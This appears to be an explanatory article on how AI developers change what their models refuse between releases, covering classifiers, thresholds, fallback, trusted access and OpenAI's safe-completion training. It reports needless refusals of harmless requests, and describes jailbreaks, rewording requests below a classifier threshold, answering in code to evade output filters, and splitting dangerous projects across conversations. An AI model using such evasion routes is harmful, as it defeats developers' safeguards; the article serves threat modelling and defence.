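# How AI developers change what their models refuse between releases, and what this means for threat modelling

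## What a refusal is, and what can change between releases

OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies sell access to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and restrict what those models will help with. For example, a model that can explain how to culture a dangerous virus or break into a company's network should decline when a stranger asks for instructions. A refusal is when a model declines to give help that it could give, so failing at a task for lack of skill is not a refusal.

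Developers change these restrictions with each new model and often between models. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost every question about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes changes, made two months later, that let the same model answer far more everyday questions about health and school-level biology. A threat model describes who might cause harm, with what means and by what steps, and what stands in the way, including filters like these. People who study misuse therefore need to know what such a change consists of, because "it refuses less now" can describe at least five different events, some of which don't help an attacker.

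Early complaints were about needless refusals. In 2023 and 2024, users and researchers found chatbots refusing harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Röttger and colleagues built the XSTest benchmark to count such refusals, and Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench. Developers responded by training their models to refuse fewer harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged at the launch of Claude 3 in March 2024 that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily, and Meta advertised lower false-refusal rates for Llama 3 a month later.

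### The layers behind a refusal

Developers combine several safeguards because they expect each one to fail sometimes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this defence in depth, a term from security engineering. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes much the same safeguards for GPT-6 Astra: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection of abuse after it happens.

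Refusals start in training, when the developer takes a model that has learned from a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of good conduct, including requests it should decline. The habit of refusing is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, so changing it takes more training. It also seems to persist. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and found that refusal behaviour within a family stayed similar across generations. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmless prompts refused on one benchmark went from 6.62% to 8.61%, while harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. Qwen models consistently refused few harmless prompts. Each family had only a few generations to compare, so the statistical evidence is weak.

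A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, describes how this works for hacking. A probe, which is a simple test run on the model's internal activity as it processes text, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model, trained for the job, then examines the escalated conversation, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Presumably this saves computation, because the second model runs only on what the probe passes on. For biology, Anthropic writes the classifier's rules into a document it calls a constitution, builds training data from the rules, and trains the classifier on that data. A classifier's scope is the list of subjects and tasks the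 developer wants blocked. Since the classifier sits outside the model, the developer can replace it at any time without changing the model.

Systems differ in what they do after blocking a request. Under fallback, the system passes the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic sent its flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user, arguing that an answer from Opus was a far better experience than none. Earlier, after a block on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic let users choose whether to continue the conversation with Sonnet 4.

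What a user sees when a request is flagged can depend on how they reached the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Flagged requests made through the API, the interface that other programs use, were refused outright unless the developer had turned fallback on. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so a tester who never searched the logs could mistake Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's.

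Other safeguards depend on the user's account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with two boundaries. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the more conservative one, which applies to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk and covers more dual-use requests, meaning requests for help that can serve harmless or harmful ends. Two people can therefore send the same request to the same model and get different answers. Developers also review past traffic. In an earlier safeguards plan, Anthropic paired its real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones. With Fable 5, it began to keep all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, which no check on a single message would reveal.

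Trusted access works in the other direction. It gives vetted users a version of the model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, has three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and is open to individuals who prove their identity.
- Red Team Access adds authorised break-in testing and the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users.
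- Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, covers testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data stay off limits in every tier, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

So one set of weights is released in several configurations. A configuration is the model as one group of users gets it, with a given set of safeguards switched on. Anthropic gives these configurations different names. Fable is the public one, and Mythos is the one for vetted users. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, using both names for one underlying model (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

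### Two ways to be wrong

A filter can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Developers often accept many false positives on purpose. Anthropic calls this a safety margin in its account of the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5. The filter blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. A user whose ordinary debugging request is blocked can't tell whether the block was a mistake or an intended result of the margin.

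The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. If the filter starts blocking requests well short of the dangerous material, a jailbreak that shifts this boundary slightly lets through only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic gave this as a reason for making the margin on Fable 5 much larger than on any earlier model.

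Companies can count false positives in two ways. In the post that introduced the margin, Anthropic called the blocks inside it false positives because the requests are harmless. The Fable 5.1 system card instead defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and the biology announcement likewise refers to out-of-scope content. The two definitions give different counts when the scope changes. If a company adds all of virology to the list, blocks on a virology student's harmless requests no longer count as false positives under the second definition, even though the student is still blocked. The number of harmless requests blocked is therefore the safer measure for comparing releases.

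Across models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts is almost uncorrelated with the rate of giving harmful answers to harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas measured both on OR-Bench and found a correlation of −0.032, so a high refusal rate is not evidence of safety. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.30% of harmful ones, while the rates for DeepSeek-R1-7B were 0.26% and 29.71%. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both (0.80% and 0.16%), and Airavata-7B did badly on both (40.70% and 11.70%).

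This is compatible with a strict trade-off inside any single filter. If the only change to a classifier is how readily it blocks, reducing one type of error will increase the other or, at best, leave it unchanged. The 21 models differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and those differences are large enough to obscure the trade-off. They are mostly small open models without separate classifiers, and the AI judges that graded their answers agreed well on which were refusals but much less well on which were harmful.

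### Five changes that look alike

Suppose a security engineer's request is blocked in August, but the same request gets an answer in September. Any of five things could explain the difference.

The developer may have changed the scope of what the model is allowed to do. Fable 5's filters restricted searching source code for vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit. Fable 5.1 is allowed to do this, but it is still not allowed to search compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software ships. Anthropic's reason is that defenders usually have the source code of what they protect, while attackers often have only the binary. A change of scope is a written decision about what to permit, and a developer can make one without improving the filter.

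Alternatively, the list may have stayed the same while the classifier threshold moved. The threshold is the score above which a classifier blocks a request, so raising it lets through more requests, both harmful and harmless. Anthropic can adjust this setting to widen or narrow its safety margin, depending on how sure it wants to be of catching harmful requests. It chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because that model is better at hacking.

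A more accurate classifier separates harmful from harmless requests better, so it can reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving the threshold cannot do. OpenAI reports a similar improvement in the refusals trained into Astra, which handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless ones. This kind of improvement doesn't help attackers and may well hinder them.

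A user's access can change while the public filter stays the same. If the engineer's employer joined the Cyber Verification Program over the summer, the engineer sees a more permissive model, but nothing changes for other users. If a developer flags an account, questions that used to work can start to fail. Reports that a model "has become stricter" or "has loosened up" are therefore hard to interpret unless the person reporting says what kind of account they used.

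The last possibility is that the model's own abilities changed. An old model that answered a request for a working exploit with useless code was not refusing, and nobody had much reason to block the request. Its successor can write the exploit, so the developer blocks the request, and the user sees a new restriction on something that never worked. Greater ability can also remove refusals, if a better model correctly treats a request to kill a computer process as harmless. The abilities a user sees can also change while the main model stays the same. Blocked biology requests to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8 in June and to the newer Opus 5 by August, so a user whose every question still triggered the filter could have noticed the answers getting better.

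Real releases combine these changes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Part of that drop comes from newly allowing users to look for vulnerabilities, which is a change in scope, and part comes from greater precision, which is a change in accuracy. The wide margin worked against the drop by adding interventions. Anthropic did not say how much each factor contributed. The same page also describes the 60% as a fall in false positives, which is a different quantity. If Anthropic used to block vulnerability-hunting intentionally and now allows it, interventions fall, but whether the earlier blocks were false positives depends on the definition.

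None of the five is a change in capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, written into a company's safety framework, at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place. A capability threshold applies to a whole model, while a classifier threshold applies to individual requests. Either can change without the other. Anthropic placed Fable 5.1's underlying model in the same, lower tier of its framework for cyber risk, below the line for fully autonomous attacks, but still chose a wider margin.

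### Where to put the line

How cautious should a filter be? There is a standard answer from decision theory, and it is short enough to derive here. Let p be the chance that a given request is harmful. Let C_block be the cost of blocking a harmless request and C_miss the cost of missing a harmful one. Blocking does damage only if the request was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. Letting the request through does damage only if it was harmful, so the expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

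p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block,

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

If C_block is 1 and a miss is 9,999 times as bad as wrongly blocking a request, the developer should block any request with a chance of harm above 1 in 10,000, or 0.0001. If a miss is only 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.001. A developer who blocks at 0.0001 is willing to turn away 9,999 harmless users to stop one harmful request. That is reasonable when the harm is an epidemic, but it would be absurd for a filter against rude jokes.

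The formula shows why a threshold that was right in March can be wrong in September.

A more capable model raises C_miss, because a successful attacker gets more out of it. If C_miss rises from 999 to 9,999, the refusal threshold drops tenfold, and many requests that used to pass should now be refused. This is the argument behind Fable 5.1's wider margin. Capability can also raise p. Anthropic expects models with exceptional hacking skill to attract people who want to misuse them, which makes a given request somewhat more likely to come from such a person.

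C_miss is the uplift, meaning the help that a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools and sources give, so it falls when rivals offer the same help. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak scores zero on the company's severity scale, even though the model does the same thing, because every security scanner detects the flaw. But if every developer measures uplift against what the others already allow, each loosening justifies the next, and the whole industry can become more permissive than any single company would have chosen.

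Better protection elsewhere in the stack also lowers C_miss. If offline monitoring and account bans stop nine in ten missed requests before they cause harm, C_miss falls from 9,999 to about 1,000, and the real-time filter's threshold can rise to roughly 0.001. Identity checks can lower p instead, because a question about virus assembly is less likely to be harmful when it comes from a verified laboratory.

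Fallback and trusted access both reduce C_block, the harm done by blocking a user. With fallback, a blocked user still gets a decent answer from a slightly weaker model. If that lowers C_block from 1 to 0.2 while C_miss stays at 999, the blocking threshold falls from 0.001 to about 0.0002. Trusted access gives separate access to the professionals whom a filter would hurt most, so blocking everyone else does even less harm. Both measures look like concessions to users, but they also make very broad filters justifiable.

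The formula is a guide to the direction of change, not a description of how companies set their filters. Companies do not publish values for the two costs. A classifier's score can be treated as a probability only after someone has checked it against real outcomes, and harm this rare provides few outcomes to check. C_miss also varies enormously, even within one subject, so there is more reason to block a request with a small chance of contributing to a pandemic than one with a large chance of defacing a website. The worst problem is that attackers reword a request until its score falls below the threshold, so p depends partly on where the developer set the threshold.

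### One percentage, two filters

In this invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. Its current filter, A, blocks 40% of the harmless requests, or 399,960, and misses 1 of the harmful ones. The developer replaces it with filter B, which blocks 6% of the harmless requests, or 59,994, and announces an 85% reduction in blocked harmless requests.

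B may be a better classifier that still misses only 1 harmful request, or a looser one that misses 10. The table scores the errors in both cases, counting each blocked harmless request as 1.

| | Filter A | B, if more accurate | B, if looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 399,960 | 59,994 | 59,994 |
| Harmful requests missed | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| All requests blocked | 400,059 | 60,093 | 60,084 |
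| Total cost if a miss costs 9,999 | 409,959 | 69,993 | 159,984 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 99,999 | 499,959 | 159,993 | 1,059,984 |

The accurate B is better than A however much harm a miss does. The looser B wrongly blocks 339,966 fewer harmless requests but lets 9 more harmful ones through, so it is an improvement only if a miss does less harm than wrongly blocking 37,774 requests. Whether or not loosening the filter was the right decision, an attacker's chance of getting a harmful request through has risen from 1% to 10%, and that tenfold rise is the important number for a threat model.

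The two versions of B differ by only 9 blocks in a million requests, which no user will notice in ordinary traffic. The developer cannot count the misses in that traffic either, because the filter did not flag them. Instead, the developer has to send in requests it already knows are harmful and count how many get through. Anthropic reports such a test for the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1, but those filters flag nearly everything in it, so the test can no longer distinguish a good filter from a slightly better one. Developers run separate jailbreak tests because plain harmful requests are easier to catch than ones a patient attacker has disguised.

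The 85% in the example matches a real figure. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its new biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85%. It attributed the drop both to a change in the boundary and to the classifier's improved ability to tell benign questions from dual-use ones. Anthropic also said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could describe a filter that misses 1 in 100 or one that misses 10 in 100, so the statement doesn't establish the miss rate.

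## OpenAI's change from refusals to safe completions

Since it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI has trained its models with a method it calls safe completion. The method teaches a model to answer part of a request, whereas a classifier can only block the request or let it through. Partial answers make a change in refusals harder to interpret, because a model that refuses less may be giving out more dangerous detail, or it may be giving harmless material to people whose requests it used to refuse.

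### One question, worded two ways

OpenAI's earlier models were trained either to comply in full or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with this approach using a question about igniting pyrogen, a material used in fireworks. The user asks for the electric current, battery, wire length and circuit resistance needed to set off small charges from 25 metres away, and for the chance of a misfire. When the question was worded like an engineering exercise, OpenAI's o3 model answered in full and listed suitable components. When the same request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 refused in one sentence.

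So an attacker only had to find the right wording to get an answer, while a fireworks technician who asked bluntly was refused. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) attributes refusals of harmless requests to the same reliance on wording.

When asked the engineering version, GPT-5 declined to give the figures or calculate the misfire rate. It pointed the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet instead, and offered to write out the circuit equations with symbols in place of numbers. The new method therefore made the model stricter on this question. Yuan and colleagues don't report a GPT-5 answer to the blunter wording, so the example doesn't show that GPT-5 treats the two versions alike.

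### How the reward works

Training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request and the written safety policy for that kind of request, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model removes the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples, with the policy text taken out of the prompt, so that the model learns to apply the policy without being shown it. OpenAI trained o3 in much the same way, except that o3 learned from its examples to choose between complying and refusing. GPT-5 learned from its examples to answer fully, answer in general terms without operational detail, or decline with a short reason and some alternatives.

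The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Two scoring models rate each answer from 0 to 1. The safety score, s, is 1 if the answer follows the policy, 0 if it clearly or severely breaks it, and something in between for minor or borderline violations. The helpfulness score, h, is high if the answer does what the user asked. It is also high if the answer helps indirectly, through useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product:

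r = h × s

Here is how four answers to the fireworks question might score. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance, with pointers to manuals | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same guidance plus a few figures | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

As OpenAI intends, general guidance receives a much higher reward than either full specifications or a bare refusal. Full specifications receive no reward, however useful they are, and a bare refusal receives very little even though it is safe.

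The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints". A strict constraint would give any violation an overall score of zero, but because the formula multiplies the two scores, an answer with a safety score of 0.8 beats a fully compliant one whenever it is more than 25% more helpful (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). How much this matters depends on how far small violations lower the safety score, which Yuan and colleagues don't report.

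With GPT-5, OpenAI changed its policy on illicit activity as well as its training method. Under the old policy, a model refused any prompt that sought or closely resembled "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The new test is meaningful facilitation, or whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, someone who asks about the most effective strategies of car thieves can now get a broad overview of commonly known methods. If the user states a harmful intent, such as "I want to blow up this building", the model should refuse even general information that the policy otherwise allows.

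### GPT-5 against o3, and a controlled experiment

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so safe completion is only one possible reason for any gap between them. For the second pair, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its smaller o4-mini. Both had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, but one learned refusals and the other learned safe completions.

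All four models answered about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers per prompt. The prompts concerned sensitive subjects, and 67% were about illicit activity. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, marked each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The table compares the safe-completion model in each pair with the refusal-trained one.

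| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 | Helpfulness, GPT-5 against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | similar | slightly higher | higher | higher |
| Dual-use | higher | slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher | higher |
| Malicious | similar | over 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher | higher |

The controlled experiment is better evidence about the method, and it showed safety gains mostly on dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts about illicit activity, the safe-completion version was slightly less safe than the refusal version. Yuan and colleagues mention this in a footnote and suggest that the extra failures were probably minor. A reward that lets helpfulness make up for small violations could produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations.

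The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts comes partly from the scoring scale. A plain refusal gets the lowest score, 1, even when refusing is correct. Adding a few sentences of safety information raises the score to 2, and offering concrete alternatives can raise it to 3. A developer might therefore get much of this gain without having the model give partial answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a method that steers responses towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses.

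Yuan and colleagues also had a separate grader, which did not have OpenAI's policy, rate unsafe answers by how severe and how likely the harm could be. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's failures were milder. On malicious prompts, the clearest change was a fall in high-severity answers, while on harmless and dual-use prompts, failures mainly shifted from moderate to low or negligible harm.

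OpenAI ran the same tests on 620 prompts related to biological risk. The two versions in the controlled comparison were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These are percentages of unsafe answers, so the serious share can fall without any reduction in serious failures. If a model gives 10 unsafe answers and its successor gives 27, with 4 serious ones each time, the serious share falls from 40% to about 15%. Yuan and colleagues rule this out for the main set of prompts by repeating the count over all answers, safe and unsafe, and the shift towards milder harm remains.

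Human reviewers gave similar verdicts. Three to five people judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| | Refusal version | Safe-completion version | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half from o3 to GPT-5.

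### OpenAI as author and examiner

OpenAI wrote the policy, rewarded the model for following it, and then tested whether the model followed it. Good results on this test show that the training worked, but they are weak evidence that the policy is right. If the policy allows an overview that is in fact dangerous, the grader marks that overview safe. OpenAI had also just changed the policy, and Yuan and colleagues don't specify whether the refusal-trained version in the controlled experiment had learned the old policy or the new one. If it had learned the old one, it may have failed in some cases because it was trained on one policy and tested on another.

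The human reviewers are a useful check because they applied their own judgement. However, OpenAI chose them for their record on office-type tasks, and someone without training in virology or explosives may not notice the detail that makes a set of instructions work. The prompts are also a limitation because they came from ordinary traffic, where few people try hard to defeat the safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports less favourable results for gpt-5-main, the faster model that succeeded GPT-4o. It was significantly safer than GPT-4o on illicit requests, which OpenAI credits to safe completions. But it was significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity. It was also no harder to jailbreak. When a known jailbreak was added to prompts about non-violent crime,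 gpt-5-main avoided unsafe output 93.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for GPT-4o.

### Why counting refusals no longer works

Suppose an older model receives 100 dual-use requests. It refuses 50 and fully answers 50, and 20 of those answers contain dangerous detail. Its successor refuses 10 and gives full or partial answers to the other 90, so the refusal rate falls from 50% to 10%. That drop doesn't show whether the successor is safer. If 5 of its answers contain dangerous detail, it gives a quarter as many dangerous answers as the older model, but if 35 do, it gives 75% more.

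It's also harder to say what counts as a refusal. GPT-5 begins its fireworks answer with "Sorry" and a statement that it can't help, but then gives a good deal of help. A program that searches for phrases like "I can't help" would count this as a refusal, while a grader looking for useful content might not.

A tester therefore has to read the answers. For harmful and dual-use requests, the important measurements are how often answers contain details that would help an attacker and how serious those details are. Harmless requests need a separate measure of how much help users receive. OpenAI now reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's responses and actions stay within policy. Outside testers can measure something similar, but they must decide for themselves which details are dangerous.

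Safe completions can also make a model look less capable than it is, because a deliberately vague answer can resemble ignorance. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI's solution, which is to use probes to detect refusals during capability tests and count each one as a success. This gives a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. However, an answer that leaves out a crucial step without saying so is presumably harder to detect than an open refusal.

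### Can an attacker add up partial answers?

An attacker could split a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless, ask them in separate conversations, and combine the answers. The reward does not discourage this, because both scoring models rate one final answer to one prompt. Ten answers can each earn a perfect safety score even if together they make a usable set of instructions.

Yuan and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, but they acknowledge a related attack, in which someone starts with a legitimate-sounding purpose and moves step by step from general discussion to quantities and tools. They respond that the reward discourages actionable detail in proportion to the risk. This is a partial defence. If every answer stays general, an attacker who collects ten of them still lacks the operational details. The defence fails when a detail is harmless in one setting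 and dangerous in another. For instance, advice on keeping a cell culture alive is part of ordinary laboratory work, but it can become dangerous when someone combines it with nine other answers.

A refusal-trained model has the same gap, since it also judges one request at a time and answers the innocent-looking ones in full. Whether safe completion makes the problem worse depends on how much attackers learn from partial answers to questions that o3 would have refused. Researchers could measure this by giving people a long task spread over many conversations and comparing their results with those of people using only a search engine, but Yuan and colleagues did not run such a test.

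OpenAI has since put part of the defence outside the model. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI worked on how well its safeguards handle context from several conversations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one of these safeguards, "safety context", which combines warning signs across a user's conversations. Its published tests cover self-harm and violence, where the danger may not be clear from any single message. OpenAI also tested Astra against automated attackers that adapt over many turns, and counted a failure if any attempt obtained unsafe help. This is a demanding test of persistence, but a set of answers that were each harmless alone would still pass it, even if they were harmful together.

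### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports that Astra gives fewer unsafe answers and fewer needless refusals than both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and that it is also less likely to lecture the user. The tests also cover what the model does when it can use outside services, because a model can write a harmless reply after taking a harmful action.

OpenAI ran these tests without classifiers or other outside safeguards, so the results describe the model itself. However, the size of the improvement is hard to judge because OpenAI built the main test set around conversations that its existing models had handled poorly. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of those models, Astra had an advantage, since a new model tends to do better on questions chosen because the old one failed them. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and test sets keep changing. Independent counts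 of refusals are therefore useful, as there is no continuous record of safe completions from GPT-5 to Astra.

Astra's limits also vary with the user's age. OpenAI trained the model to apply stricter rules on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and dangerous challenges for anyone the company knows or predicts to be under 18. An adult tester will therefore not see these rules applied.

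### The Model Spec of October 2026

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI did this because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address.

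The revision changed less about refusals than its apparent move from rules to values suggests. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that most of the detailed guidance OpenAI removed concerned style, and that harm minimisation still includes respect for firm safety boundaries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users essentially the same. He still reads the five values as rules of action. One rule did become weaker, as users can now override the instruction to control and communicate side effects, which previously only OpenAI could set.

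A new subsection on context could affect refusals more. It explains how the model should use earlier conversations, stored memories and other evidence to infer what a user intends. Safe-completion training made answers depend less on guesses about intent, but this guidance gives the model more evidence for those guesses. The two are compatible if policy limits what an answer may contain and context only helps the model choose among permitted answers. Even then, a tester with a new account might never see the replies that users with a long history get.

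OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Reading the Spec therefore cannot replace testing the model. The Spec also does not settle where the boundary should be in difficult cases. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, which makes them little help with dual-use requests.

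## Anthropic's biology filters, from Claude Opus 4 to Fable 5

OpenAI changed what its models refuse by retraining them, whereas Anthropic has changed what it blocks in biology mostly by replacing the classifier that sits outside the model. The same safeguard can therefore be compared at three points. The filter was narrow on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, very broad on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and less broad after a revision that August. Over the same fifteen months, Anthropic changed its view of whom the filter has to stop, which explains much of what the filter still blocks.

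### A precaution on Claude Opus 4

At the time, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background obtain, make or use such weapons. Models over the threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which combine filters with tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

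Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold that required stricter protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tests for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Neither result settled the question, and such judgements take longer as models get closer to a threshold. Anthropic's policy allowed it to apply the stricter protections while it was still uncertain. The company wanted practice with them before it was certain to need them, and it reserved the right to remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

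At first the filter covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic did not intend it to block single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic designed it to stop the kind of attacker described in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), someone without specialist training who would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Such a person can't reliably tell good advice from bad or fill in a missing step, so blocking most of the weapon-specific questions is enough to stop them, even if a few answers get through.

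Anthropic therefore aimed mainly to prevent universal jailbreaks, single prompting tricks that work on nearly every question in a field. It expected that a highly effective and publicly known one would exist on at most one day in every five to ten. A footnote to the May 2025 announcement, reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering, excludes most nation-state threats from the scope of ASL-3.

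### How Anthropic builds the classifier

Anthropic's researchers had published the method in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It starts from a constitution, a list of kinds of request in plain English. For Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses into three groups: prohibited, clearly permissible, and possibly permissible but relevant to the threat. The constitution includes permitted categories, such as explaining high-school chemistry, because a classifier trained only on descriptions of danger tends to block harmless requests on related topics too.

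A language model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse then writes questions across all the categories, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Software creates more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. Anthropic also adds ordinary harmless questions from contractors.

The 2025 design trained two classifiers on this material. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer while the model is still writing it. The second has a harder job, because it must stop a harmful answer before the harmful part reaches the user. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Training minimises

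L = λ × L_text + Σ L_error(y, p_t),

where y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. L_error is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the truth, and the sum runs over every position in the answer. L_text is the ordinary penalty for predicting text badly, which Sharma and colleagues include to stabilise training, and λ sets its weight. In use, the system cuts the answer off as soon as p_t passes the classifier threshold.

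One high score anywhere therefore ends the answer, which causes some false positives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that reduces the problem by averaging scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single alarming word in a harmless paragraph counts for less.

In the last step, Anthropic tests the classifier on harmless traffic and known attacks, and pays people to try to break it. When someone succeeds, Anthropic can generate variations on the attack and retrain the classifier. In one trial described in 2025, retraining on older attacks cut the success rate of newer ones from 11% to 0.53%, but raised the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, although putting one into service could take days. A filter can therefore become noticeably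 stricter for biologists within a week, without a new model or any change to the written rules.

### Blocked attacks and added refusals

Sharma and colleagues reported both kinds of error. They first invited people to break a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over more than 3,000 hours, nobody got full answers to all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers then trained a lighter version to block information on chemical weapons and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. On real traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, and compute use rose by 23.7%.

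Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. It was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, and 0.38% of that is only 19 conversations. The summary also reports that in a week-long public challenge in February 2025, four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more.

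Between Opus 4 and Fable 5, Anthropic rebuilt the system. Attackers had learned to make the model answer in code, so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to read both together. A probe screens everything first, as in the later cybersecurity filters, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to this stronger classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted average of the two:

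z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The table gives their results for four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

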